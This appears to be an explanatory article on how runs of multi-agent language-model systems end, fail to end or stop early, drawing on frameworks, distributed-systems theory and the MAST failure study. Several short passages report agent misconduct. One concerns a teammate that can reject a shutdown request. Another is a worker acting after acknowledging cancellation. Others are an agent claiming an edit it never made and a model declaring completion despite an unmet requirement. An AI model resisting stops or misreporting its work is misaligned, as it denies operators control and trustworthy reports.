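# Termination failures and runaway loops in multi-agent language-model systems

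## How a run of several language-model agents ends

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The action may be a web search, an edit to a file, a command on a computer or a message to another agent. A multi-agent system, or team, is several agents that exchange messages or delegate parts of one task to each other. Developers build such teams for programming, research, and drafting and checking documents. The harness is the ordinary program code around the models that runs the loops, passes the messages and enforces any limits. A run is a team's work on one task, from the first instruction to the end, and a trace is the log of all the run's messages and actions.

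Each call to a language model returns one reply, and the harness then either makes another call or ends the run. The rule that determines which happens is the run's termination condition. A faulty condition can end a run before the task is finished, or it can fail to end the run at all. Microsoft's guide to ending runs in its AutoGen toolkit, *Termination*, starts from the second problem, that "a run can go on forever".

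### The loop of a single agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its toolkit for building agents on Claude models, describes the loop step by step. The harness sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions such as reading a file or running a command. The model responds with text, tool requests or both. If it requests tools, the harness runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Anthropic counts each such round as a turn.

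The documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in an authentication module. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then reports this in a short reply with no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and returns the reply.

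The harness ended this run because the last reply contained no tool call, not because the tests passed. If the model had written the same sentence after only reading the code, the loop would still have ended with the label "success", which the toolkit gives to normal endings. Developers can add a check of the result at this point, but they have to write it themselves. In long runs, when the conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens, and these could include an instruction about when to stop.

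### How several loops make a team

The simplest team is a fixed sequence of roles. Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and the run ends when the last agent's loop ends. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a similar but less rigid arrangement called a handoff, in which an agent can pass the conversation to a specialist. The harness then switches to that agent and continues the same loop.

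Other teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and collects their results. In Anthropic's toolkit, the orchestrator starts a "subagent" with a tool call. The subagent begins with a fresh conversation, runs its own loop until it finishes, and returns only its final reply. If it stops too early but reports success, the orchestrator has only that report to go on unless it inspects the work itself. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a more active orchestrator, called a manager, which plans the task, assigns the pieces, checks a progress ledger after every round and makes a new plan when the team stops advancing. The developer sets limits on this process; the sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets.

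In a shared chat, every agent sees the full conversation and the agents speak one at a time. Either plain code (for example, a fixed rotation) or another model picks the next speaker.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental arrangement with less central control. A lead agent adds tasks to a shared list, its teammates claim them and work in parallel, and all the agents message each other through mailboxes. A teammate goes idle when it runs out of work, but a new message can restart it. No single reply ends the run, so a person or a program has to determine when the whole team has finished.

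### What can end a run

Most stops begin with something a model writes. These model-issued stops come in three forms, and each has its own way of misfiring.

The oldest way to end a run appears to be a stop phrase. The developer tells the model to write a word such as "TERMINATE" when the work is complete, and the harness searches each message for that word. The harness may find the word in a sentence that means something else, or miss the signal because the model worded it differently.

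When a reply without a tool call ends the loop, as in the test-fixing example, the model needs no special word to stop. But any text-only reply then ends the loop, including one in which the model announces its next step without taking it.

A harness can provide a dedicated completion tool, which the model calls only to declare the task finished. A program can detect this call unambiguously, but the model still decides when to make it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a case from a telecom benchmark in which the task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called the completion tool anyway, and the harness stopped.

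A designer can allow only one agent to end the run. If this rule exists only in the agents' instructions, another agent can break it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in ChatDev, a simulated software company of agents, in which the agent playing the product chief ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Harness code that ignored stop signals from every agent but the chief executive would have prevented this.

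A hard bound is a limit that the harness enforces regardless of what the models write. It can be a maximum number of turns or messages, a time limit, or a budget in money or tokens (the units of text providers use to measure usage). *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main frameworks all offer hard bounds, although developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place. The paper does not count an exit that depends on a model's output as a bound, since the model may never produce that output. In Anthropic's toolkit, the limits on turns and spending are both off by default.

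How a developer combines termination conditions matters as much as which ones they choose. In AutoGen, a developer can join a ten-message cap and an approval phrase with OR, so that the run ends when either condition is met. If they use AND instead, the run ends only when both are met, so a team that never reaches approval continues past ten messages.

### A survey of seventeen frameworks

It is hard to say how common each kind of ending is in practice, but Wang and colleagues provide a count for frameworks, the ready-made harnesses on which developers build. In an appendix, they examine what determines whether the agent loop continues after a turn in seventeen widely used frameworks, and where the signal behind that decision comes from. Before collecting any evidence, they defined three categories: decisions that the framework's code computes from its own state (including hard bounds), decisions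 based on a signal the model generated, and hybrids that offer more than one of these. Every entry needed a primary source, a verbatim quotation and an access date, and they recorded the evidence as incomplete if any of these was missing.

In normal use, thirteen of the seventeen rely on a model-issued stop, three on the harness, and one remained unclassified. Sorting the thirteen by the entries for each framework gives this breakdown:

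| What ends the loop in normal use | Number | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase in the model's text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A reply without a tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A completion call | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| A model-issued stop of undocumented form | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A rule or counter in the harness | 3 | LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel, Dify |
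| Evidence incomplete | 1 | CrewAI |

Some frameworks combine methods from more than one row. LangGraph also lets developers write their own rules for moving from step to step, and several frameworks in the upper rows also have an optional or default cap. Wang and colleagues class such a cap as a backstop and not as evidence of completion, because a turn counter goes up by one whether the turn advanced the task, repeated an earlier step or undid the previous one. A run that hits a limit of thirty turns may have finished the task at turn five and wasted the rest, or it may have been one step short. In the test-fixing example, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent just before the edit.

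The seventeen frameworks were chosen for coverage rather than at random, and each counts equally, however many users it has. Defaults also change. The survey covers the loop of a single agent, so it doesn't show how a run of several agents ends. Still, with a majority this large, it matters in practice whether models can tell when a task is complete. In the same paper's experiments, their progress reports were reliable at some stages of a task and unreliable at others.

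Wang and colleagues then examined the same question in five systems that run inside finished products such as voice assistants, home automation and coding agents, by reading the source code. All five check whether the model requested a tool, and some also cap the number of rounds, at ten in Home Assistant and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. OpenHands marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call. The code defines this state as having completed the task, although a separate state exists for runs that are stuck. An agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task is therefore logged as a success, so anyone who studies traces can't rely on such labels alone.

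### Four errors on one small example

Suppose two agents, a writer and a reviewer, have to produce a slogan for an electric car. They take turns posting in a shared chat. The reviewer has instructions to criticise each draft and to write "APPROVED" once the slogan meets the brief. The harness ends the run when a message from the reviewer contains that word, or after ten messages. In a good run, the writer drafts a slogan, the reviewer objects, the writer revises it, the reviewer writes "APPROVED", and the harness ends the run after four messages.

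An overrun is any continuation after the task is finished or has turned out to be impossible. It appears at once if the developer drops the rule that ends the run when an agent writes a set word, and keeps only a cap on turns. Microsoft's guide to group chats includes a sample run with a cap of five turns. The reviewer ends the fourth turn with "Approved for use", and the writer uses the fifth to say thank you and repeat its slogan. One extra message costs almost nothing, but because an agent writes something whenever it gets a turn, a cap of fifty would have led to 46 messages after the approval.

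Step repetition can begin well before the task is done. For example, the reviewer asks for a shorter slogan, the writer sends back the same one with a new introduction, and the reviewer repeats the objection. The harness can cause repetition as easily as the agents can. In another of Microsoft's code samples, a researcher agent keeps getting turns until one of its messages contains the words "I have finished". If it writes "My research is complete" instead, it gets another turn even though it has nothing left to find. An overrun is a runaway loop if it repeats the same costly steps and no hard bound ends it.

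Premature termination means that the run ends before it meets the task's requirements. The reviewer may write "APPROVED" in response to a slogan that ignores half the brief, or the harness may treat a refusal as approval. Microsoft's sample code for letting only a reviewer end the run checks whether the reviewer's message contains the string "approve", ignoring case, so "I cannot approve this yet" would end the run.

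A hard bound can also cut a run short. In a logged example in the AutoGen guide, one agent writes a haiku about Paris and another reviews it, both using the older model GPT-4o, under a limit of three messages that includes the task itself. The critic objects that the first line, "Gentle rain whispers", has only four syllables, although it has the five that the form requires, and the run ends before the poet can reply. When the developer lets the team continue, the poet revises the line, the critic writes "APPROVE", and the poet uses the last available message to thank the critic. The log appears to show a premature stop followed by an overrun, but the first stop looks premature only because the critic miscounted. When another model's opinion is the only test of completion, an error in that opinion can make a correct ending look wrong, or the reverse.

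The remaining error is two agents each waiting for the other. For example, the reviewer says it will approve the final version once it arrives, while the writer says the version will be final once the reviewer approves it. The symptoms depend on how the agents' loops are connected. In a chat with fixed turns, the harness keeps calling both agents, and they politely repeat themselves until the run reaches its cap. In a team with mailboxes, both agents may go idle, which uses little compute, but the phrase that signals the end of the run never appears. A shared task list can produce the same standstill even when the agents understand each other. In Anthropic's teams, no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are marked "completed". If the reviewer sends its approval as a message but forgets to mark the review as completed, the writer's next task stays locked.

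Cemri and colleagues list three of these errors among their fourteen failure types: step repetition, not recognising that the task is complete, and premature termination. They have no separate type for mutual waiting, so it would have to go under a related one.

### Whose failure it is

The same trace can come from a failure of the model or a failure of the harness. A run can end too early because the reviewer model approved a bad slogan, or because the harness read "I cannot approve this yet" as an approval. In the second case the model's reply was correct, so a better model would not help. The writer's superfluous thanks are also mostly a harness failure, since the code gave the writer a turn after the approval.

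Some harness failures are invisible until a run goes wrong. A developer who replaces Microsoft's standard group-chat orchestrator with a custom one has to set the round limit and termination condition again inside it, because the framework ignores the values set in the usual place. Anthropic's agent teams let developers run a check whenever a teammate is about to go idle and send it back to work if the check fails. This helps with agents that quit early, but a faulty check that can never pass will keep sending back an agent that was right to stop.

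Cemri and colleagues argue that many multi-agent failures come from system design, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. This is plausible for stopping errors caused by a faulty string match or a missing limit. But in many cases both the design and the model contribute. For example, a vague instruction about when to approve leaves the model to guess, and a stronger model may guess better.

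### Stops from outside

The endings described so far depend on conditions the developer set before the run began. These include hard bounds, even though they cut the models off. An imposed stop comes from outside those conditions, such as when a user loses interest, an operator sees damage, or a company withdraws a system. It can happen when the task is half done and every agent still has good reason to continue under its own instructions.

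Some imposed stops are messages to the model, and others halt the process directly. In Anthropic's teams, the lead can send a teammate a shutdown request, which works only if the teammate complies; it may instead reject the request with an explanation. A user can also select the teammate and press a key, and the harness then stops it without asking. Agno's *Team Run Cancellation* describes a command that cancels a running team through the framework's programming interface, which also depends on the harness rather than the model.

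A run that pauses because an agent needs a person's permission for an action has neither finished nor failed. OpenAI advises developers to treat such a run as interrupted and to resume it later from the same state.

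## What theory says about detecting that a group has finished

When agents work in parallel and message each other, the end of one agent's loop doesn't show that the team has finished. Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago in programs that run across several machines, and they call it termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) gives the standard definition. Each machine, or node, is either active or passive. An active node can compute and send messages, while a passive node can do neither until an incoming message makes it active again. The computation has terminated when every node is passive and no message is in transit. A detection algorithm must never announce termination too early (safety), and once the computation has terminated, some node must eventually detect it (liveness).

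This closely fits a team with mailboxes, since an agent whose loop has ended does nothing until a new message restarts it. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that such teams resemble distributed systems more generally, because the members of both see only their own part of the situation, coordinate through messages, work at the same time and can fail. They also point out that agents write to each other in natural language, which can be ambiguous, and can fail by getting the content wrong, whereas the classical models mostly assume well-defined faults such as crashes. Ambiguity does little harm when detecting termination, as long as the harness counts messages without interpreting them. Content errors are a bigger problem because counting messages doesn't reveal them.

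### Quiescence, deadlock and livelock

A team is quiescent when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. A quiescent team may have finished, given up or got stuck.

Deadlock is one way of being stuck. *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress* (Ho, Smith and Hand, 2005) defines a set of threads, the parallel strands of a program, as deadlocked if each is waiting for an event that only another thread in the set can generate. The writer who waits for approval and the reviewer who waits for a final version meet this definition. If both are idle with empty mailboxes, they are also quiescent.

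In a livelock, the agents keep acting but bring the task no closer to its end. Ho and colleagues note that earlier authors used the word inconsistently, for starvation, infinite execution or any failure to make progress. They associate livelock with a lack of forward progress, meaning "useful computation towards termination", and concede that judging this requires knowing what the program is for. Their simplest example is a browser loading two pages that redirect to each other. A livelocked team is never quiescent, so a correct termination detector will never report anything about it.

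Language-model agents can deadlock, at least in a laboratory version of the problem. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses Dijkstra's dining philosophers, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all of them take the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When the agents moved simultaneously and without messages, teams deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13.3% for random moves. The difference between GPT-5.2 and random play is within the noise. With three rounds of discussion before each move, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes. Telling even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left had the same result. The measure is looser than the textbook definition of deadlock, since it also counts episodes that ran out of time,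 and an agent could have broken the circle by putting its fork down.

### Two idle workers and a late message

Suppose an orchestrator has asked a coder to fix a bug and a tester to run the existing tests. The tester finishes first and goes idle, and when the orchestrator polls it, it answers "idle". The coder then finishes the fix, sends the tester a request to rerun the tests, and goes idle. The orchestrator polls the coder, which also answers "idle", and declares the run over. A moment later the request arrives, and the tester starts working again.

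Both answers were true, but the orchestrator could not detect the message in transit between the workers. A second poll would help only if the message arrived between the two polls.

Counting messages works better. In Safra's algorithm, which Fokkink and colleagues extend, each node records how many messages it has sent minus how many it has received. A token travels round all the nodes, adding up these numbers, and each node passes it on only when passive. If we count only messages within the team, and not the polls or their answers, the orchestrator contributes 2 for the tasks it sent, the coder 0 (one message received, one sent) and the tester −1 for the task it received. The sum is 1, so one message is outstanding. However, the sum can be 0 even when a message is in transit. If the token counts the receipt of one message but visited its sender before it was sent, the resulting −1 can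 cancel the +1 of a different message still in transit. A node that receives a message therefore marks itself, and if the token finds a mark, it must go round again.

A harness that runs every agent in one process can avoid most of this difficulty by checking all the agents and mailboxes in a single step. The difficulty returns when agents run on different machines or pass work to outside services.

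### The Dijkstra-Scholten algorithm on a delegation tree

A method from 1980 suits delegation especially well. Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, consider work that starts at one node and spreads as nodes send messages to others. Every message has to be answered, sooner or later, by an acknowledgement. Each node tracks two numbers: *C*, the acknowledgements it owes, and *D*, the acknowledgements it is waiting for. The sender of the message that woke it becomes its parent. A node may send an acknowledgement only if

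*C* > 1, or *C* = 1 and *D* = 0.

A process can acknowledge later messages at any time, but it must leave the message from its parent that engaged it until last, and acknowledge it only when it is waiting for nothing. It then detaches and can't send anything until a new message engages it again.

On the coder and tester, the bookkeeping runs as follows.

| Event | Orchestrator waits for | Coder owes / waits for | Tester owes / waits for |
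|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks arrive | 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Tester finishes and acknowledges its task | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coder sends the rerun request | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Request arrives, coder becomes the tester's parent | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Tester reruns the tests and acknowledges | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coder acknowledges its task | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the third row, where polling went wrong, the coder has finished its own work but can't detach because it is still waiting for one acknowledgement, so the orchestrator keeps waiting too. The orchestrator may acknowledge the user's original request only after the last row, and that acknowledgement signals that the whole group has finished.

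The announcement can't come too early. The engaged nodes form a tree, and a node detaches only when it is waiting for no acknowledgements, which means it has no children. The tree therefore loses only leaves, and the orchestrator, at the root, detaches last. The announcement also always comes once the work has stopped. Any acknowledgements still outstanding at that point would have to form cycles, and the one for the user's request can't be on a cycle because no agent delegates work to the user.

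Many teams follow this scheme without explicit bookkeeping. When an orchestrator starts subagents with tool calls and waits for the replies, each reply serves as an acknowledgement. The bookkeeping becomes necessary once workers can message each other directly or leave work running in the background.

Crashes break acknowledgement-based detection, because a worker that fails before it acknowledges leaves every process above it waiting forever. Fokkink and colleagues explain that a remedy generally requires a perfect failure detector, which detects every crash and never reports a slow node as crashed. Designers can build one if they know upper limits on network delays and processing times. An agent whose next command might take a second or a day has no such limit unless the harness sets one.

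### What the all-clear leaves open

The algorithm detects that no agent is working, but the task may still be unfinished. If the tester misreads the results and reports a pass, the acknowledgements in the table stay the same. If the writer and the reviewer are waiting for each other, and the harness acknowledges a message whenever an agent goes idle, the tree collapses and the orchestrator reports that a deadlocked run has finished. Misra and Chandy adapted the scheme to detect termination or deadlock in *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes*, but distinguishing the two still doesn't measure the quality of the work.

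Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, narrow this gap by tracking pieces of work as well as activity. Their agents have no fixed roles. Each subtask or result is an "event" that lands in an agent's buffer, and the agent can act on it, leave it waiting, forward it or discard it. The harness draws a graph that links every event to the agent activation that produced it and to the activations it triggered. A run ends when an agent submits a final answer. On this graph they define four errors of reachability and termination, each with an automatic repair:

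| Error | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits while some unresolved event has no path to the submission | Return the submission to that agent with information on the unresolved events |
| Missing termination | No unresolved work remains, but no submission follows within a set time | Tell the agents that all work is exhausted |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for longer than a set time | Send it back to the agent that produced it |
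| Deadlock | Unresolved work remains, but no agent becomes active within a set time | Broadcast a new event to all agents |

The polling orchestrator terminated early in this sense, because the rerun request had no path to its final answer. Deadlock here requires only that all agents are silent while work remains, even if they aren't waiting on each other in a circle. It can arise because an agent wakes only when its buffer changes, so if every agent decides to wait, no buffer changes and they all keep waiting. All four conditions concern structure, so a subtask still counts as resolved even if an agent has done it badly.

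Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on two artificial tasks whose size they could count exactly, so they could measure error as the share of the task left out plus any share done in excess. With ten runs per setting, the repairs lowered the mean error in nine of ten settings. The largest relative drop was 83%, from 0.100 to 0.017, with six agents on a task within their capacity, but it was not statistically significant in their tests (p = 0.271). Error fell significantly in only three settings. In all three, the task was twice the size the team could process, and the error stayed above 0.5 even with the repairs.

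The number of detected errors rose in every setting, in one from 2.6 to 9.1 per run. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the repairs keeping a team working when it would otherwise have submitted an incomplete answer. In a single trial with twenty agents, the unrepaired team produced nothing in 120 seconds, while the repaired team gave a valid answer within 70 seconds, after the harness caught four early terminations, one missing termination and one orphaned event. The paper's definitions look more useful than its measured gains. It doesn't name the language model behind the agents, so it is hard to guess how often a current model would make these errors.

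### Why no checker can settle the question in advance

These methods detect that a team has finished only after it has happened. No general procedure can determine beforehand, from code and prompts, whether a team will stop by itself, because the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is undecidable.

No checker can read the code and prompts of any team and always predict correctly whether the run will end. If one existed, a developer could write a harness that first applies the checker to its own team and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The harness would call the agents forever if the prediction was that the run will end, and stop at once if the prediction was that it never will, so the checker would be wrong either way.

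The proof shows that no single method can work for every team, but many individual cases are easy. A chat capped at ten messages will end as long as each reply does. A static check can flag known bad patterns, as *$\lambda_A$* (2026) does for group chats with neither a turn limit nor a termination message. Developers can also check only the coordination between agents. In *TraceFix* (2026), a language model writes the team's coordination rules as a formal protocol, and a program called a model checker explores the protocol's possible states to look for deadlocks and undelivered messages. This covers the order of locks and messages, but not the quality of the agents' work.

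For most real teams, a more ordinary obstacle is that whether the run ends depends on what the models write in response to web pages and test results that nobody has seen yet. The same prompt can also produce a stop phrase on one run but not the next. Dijkstra and Scholten avoid the question of whether a run ends by considering only computations in which each node provably sends a finite number of messages. Two agents that thank each other endlessly violate that assumption, and their orchestrator would wait forever for the last acknowledgement.

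### What a hard bound secures

A hard limit on turns supplies the missing proof that a run will end, but the limit has to cover the whole team. Suppose each agent may take ten turns and start one subagent per turn, with three levels of agents in all. The orchestrator's ten turns can lead to 100 turns on the second level and 1,000 on the third, for a total of 1,110. If the number of levels is unlimited, a cap on each agent doesn't guarantee that the run will end, but a single budget shared by the whole team does. Each step also needs a timeout, because the turn count doesn't rise while a command hangs.

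A hard bound, such as a turn cap, can stop a run but doesn't finish the task. Wang and colleagues write that frameworks combining model-issued stops with runtime rules separate normal completion from "failure containment". A hard bound is a form of containment. Ho and colleagues propose an intermediate approach, a watchdog timer that resets only when the program reaches a state its developer has listed as progress. For a coding team, that state might be a test passing for the first time. Such a timer can catch a livelock long before a generous turn cap would, but someone has to define progress for each task, and the timer can go off during a slow stretch of useful work.

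### Confirming a stop from outside

Suppose an operator orders the team to stop halfway through, and the orchestrator passes the order on. To confirm that the stop has worked, the operator has to know that every worker has halted and that no message in transit can restart one. These are the two conditions for termination, so confirming an imposed stop is itself a termination-detection problem.

A stop order can also miss work that is being handed off. The coder may delegate work to a new subagent just before the order arrives. The orchestrator, which tracks only the coder and the tester, receives "stopped" from both while the delegation message starts a third worker. One repair, suggested by the Dijkstra-Scholten rule, is for each worker to confirm the stop only after everything it has started has confirmed it too. A harness that controls every process can instead refuse all new messages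 and halt the processes directly, but it cannot control outside services.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) work out what confirmation would require in that wider setting. In their example, a controller receives a successful cancellation response and revokes the agent's access token, and the local process exits. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still act on it. They reproduced such a late action in a small simulation without real outside services. A worker acknowledged the cancellation and then presented an action it had scheduled earlier. The receiving end accepted the action after a cancellation alone and after a central ledger had withdrawn the task's authority. It rejected the action only after installing its own block on actions under the old authority.

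Idleness is also the wrong test for such a stop, because every process may be idle while a scheduled job waits to act tomorrow, and a shared worker may be busy with a different task that nobody wants to stop. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether the stopped task can still cause any new action, and they allow three verdicts: yes, no and indeterminate. A timeout never turns an indeterminate verdict into a successful stop. They prove that if a service within the task's reach offers neither a complete list of pending work nor an enforceable block, no observer can always reach a correct yes or no from the remaining evidence.

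## The Berkeley failure taxonomy of 2025 and its figures on stopping

Theory shows which stopping errors a team of agents can make, but researchers have to read the logs of real runs to find out which ones occur. Cemri and colleagues, based at UC Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, posted a first study of such logs in March 2025 with 151 traces. They later expanded it to 1,642 traces and published the larger study the same year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has fourteen failure types, three of which concern stopping.

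### From logs to labels

Six annotators with experience of agent systems read about 150 traces from five systems, at least thirty from each. MetaGPT and ChatDev both simulate a software company. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. The AppWorld team has a supervisor and one agent for each service, such as email or music. AG2 is a framework descended from AutoGen, and the annotators read its attempts at school mathematics problems.

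The annotators used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. They marked and named each problem they found, compared it with those they had already named, and continued until further traces added nothing new. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them. If the six divided the work evenly and stayed close to those figures, each covered about five lines a second, so they probably skimmed a good deal. Skimming is reasonable for logs full of code, but it makes superfluous turns easy to miss.

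Three of the annotators then tested whether they could apply the list consistently, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of decisions on which two people agree, and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Kappa was only 0.24 on the first five traces. The annotators rewrote the definitions, merged some types and split others, and reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds, so it is based on ten traces. Cemri and colleagues report 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems not used to build the list.

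The 1,642 traces were too long for people to read them all, so a model did most of the labelling. OpenAI's o1 was given the definitions, some examples and a trace, and decided which of the fourteen failure types were present. Its agreement with the human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.77. It matched them on 94% of decisions, but that figure is high partly because most types are absent from most traces. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would give agreement on about 74%. About one in six of the model's positive labels was wrong, and it missed almost a quarter of the failures the humans found.

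Cemri and colleagues report in the March version that this check used ten traces. With fourteen types, that is 140 decisions, but only ten for each type, including premature termination. The agreement of 0.77 therefore applies to all the types together, and the model could be much better or worse than that on the types that concern stopping. This uncertainty affects the prevalence figures in every version, because even in March the experts published detailed labels for only 15 traces and o1 labelled the rest.

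Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the labelled collection, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, has 1,242 traces, 400 fewer than the full study. The missing traces may be the 400 that the study includes from open-source models.

### Three labels for stopping errors

Step repetition is the "unnecessary reiteration of previously completed steps". In one HyperAgent run to fix a bug in a plotting library, the planner wrote the same opening analysis twice, word for word, and the agent that searches the code announced the same search twice. The run ended with the planner deciding to wait for a reply from the user.

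The label leaves out some behaviour that an operator would also call a loop. Cemri and colleagues excluded text that a model repeats within its own output, since this also happens in single-agent systems. They describe a ChatDev run in which the programmer agent talked with other roles for seven cycles without changing its first draft of a word game. This is close to a livelock, but they present it as poor coordination between agents. Their final list of failures also excludes mere inefficiency, such as when an AppWorld team spent ten rounds fetching ten songs one at a time, although a single call would have returned all ten.

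Agents are "unaware of termination conditions" if they don't recognise or understand the criteria that should end their interaction, which may lead them to continue unnecessarily. This is the closest match to an overrun, but the definition includes a cause, lack of understanding, and someone reading a log can see only that the conversation continued.

Premature termination means ending "a dialogue, interaction or task" before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives. The term covers a single exchange within a run as well as the whole run. In the published example, a HyperAgent run on a bug in Flask, a toolkit for web applications, one agent stopped too early but the run continued. The editing agent reported that it had changed a function when it had not. The next agent ran a test, which failed, and concluded that the change was missing.

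### What the percentages count

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues put step repetition at 15.7%, unawareness of termination conditions at 12.4% and premature termination at 6.2%. These are shares of all the failure labels in the collection, not of runs, and the fourteen types add up to about 100%. A run can have many labels, so the share of runs with a given failure is usually much higher.

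An intermediate version with just over 200 traces allows an estimate of how much higher the per-run rates are. Its fourteen percentages, given to two decimals, all match whole-number counts out of 601. If 601 was the number of labels, step repetition accounts for 103 of them, unawareness of termination for 59 and premature termination for 47. The annotator marks each type as present or absent in a trace, so these counts are also numbers of runs. About half of the runs would then have contained step repetition, nearly 30% unawareness of termination and nearly a quarter premature termination.

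| | Share of labels, intermediate version | Labels (calculated) | Share of runs (calculated) | Share of labels, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 17.14% | 103 | about 50% | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 9.82% | 59 | nearly 30% | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | 7.82% | 47 | nearly 25% | 6.2% |

The March percentages similarly fit a total of 382 labels, or about 2.5 per trace. No type had more than 15.2% of them, which is less than step repetition's share in either later version. The share of the category that contains premature termination and two kinds of faulty checking fell from 31.41% in March to 21.30% in the intermediate version.

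A label's share can fall because other failures became more common or because the researchers added different systems, so these shifts are not good evidence of a change in how agents behave. Calculating shares of all labels also gives more weight to runs with many failures. The public dataset, *MAD*, includes a ChatDev run with at least nine of the fourteen labels, followed by one with hardly any among those shown. The first run affects the percentages at least as much as nine runs with one label each.

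The 400 open-source traces probably explain part of the shift between the later two versions. Unawareness of termination makes up 14.3% of their labels and premature termination 5.2%, so adding the traces would raise the overall share of unawareness and lower that of premature termination, which is what happened. The traces can't explain the fall in step repetition, which makes up 17.3% of their labels.

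### The ribbon problem

The published example of unawareness of termination is an AG2 conversation about a word problem. Monica has some ribbon and wants to make gift bows, but the problem gives neither the length of the ribbon nor the size of a bow. The assistant points this out and says that the problem can't be solved. Its partner, "mathproxyagent", answers "Continue. Please keep solving the problem until you need to query." The assistant repeats that it lacks information, then apologises and asks for more, and gets the same answer both times. Cemri and colleagues comment that the partner keeps asking to continue even though the problem is clearly unsolvable.

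The partner's reply is scripted, although it looks like the reply of an agent that doesn't understand the situation when the other agent does. *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the design behind this conversation. A language model works on the problem, and a "user proxy agent" plays the user. The proxy runs any Python code in the model's message and returns the output. If it finds no code, it sends the fixed "Continue" message seen in the ribbon conversation, which includes a reminder to put the answer in `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around a result.

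AG2's documentation confirms this for the version in the framework. *MathUserProxyAgent* describes a default automatic reply, which the proxy sends when it has no code output or model reply to send. With the standard settings, the conversation stops only when a message meets the termination condition or the proxy reaches its maximum number of automatic replies. AG2's *Auto Generated Agent Chat* explains in a worked example that the termination condition is the appearance of `\boxed{}` in the assistant's response.

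The assistant's first three replies contained no code and no box, so the harness could only send the fixed text each time. Only one model was involved, so a misunderstanding between models could not have been the cause. The designers had equated finishing with having an answer, so the harness could not detect a correct refusal. The model could have ended the exchange by putting something like "no solution" in the box, but its instructions reserved the box for an answer. Cemri and colleagues later tried a prompt that tells the model to box "None" when data are missing, which closes this gap.

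The harness has some protection against loops. Wu and colleagues limited conversations to 15 messages in their experiments, so the ribbon conversation would be an overrun, not a runaway loop. The proxy also detects when the model sends the same code twice or gets the same output twice, and prompts it to try a new approach. After three errors in a row, it prompts the model to reconsider the step. These checks apply only to code and its results, so a model that repeats a refusal in plain words never triggers them.

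The fixed reply is useful because models often pause halfway. In another AG2 conversation from the same study, the assistant explains how to find a missing quiz score but doesn't box an answer. The proxy sends "Continue", the assistant boxes 130, and the conversation ends. The correct answer is 60, because the eight known scores add up to 570 and nine quizzes averaging 70 need 630. The assistant had counted ten quizzes. The proxy accepted its wrong answer at once under the same rule that had kept the other conversation going after a correct refusal.

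Wu and colleagues anticipated one kind of early stop. A model sometimes writes code and, in the same message, guesses what the code will return and boxes the guess. In that case, the proxy ignores the box, runs the code and continues the conversation.

The example shows that some of the labels behind the 12.4% describe a harness that had no way to end the run, although the label's name suggests an agent that didn't understand when to stop. Cemri and colleagues file the type under system design issues, which suits the ribbon case. But the label also covers cases in which a model had a usable way to stop and ignored it, and the study doesn't count the two separately.

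### The same model in two architectures

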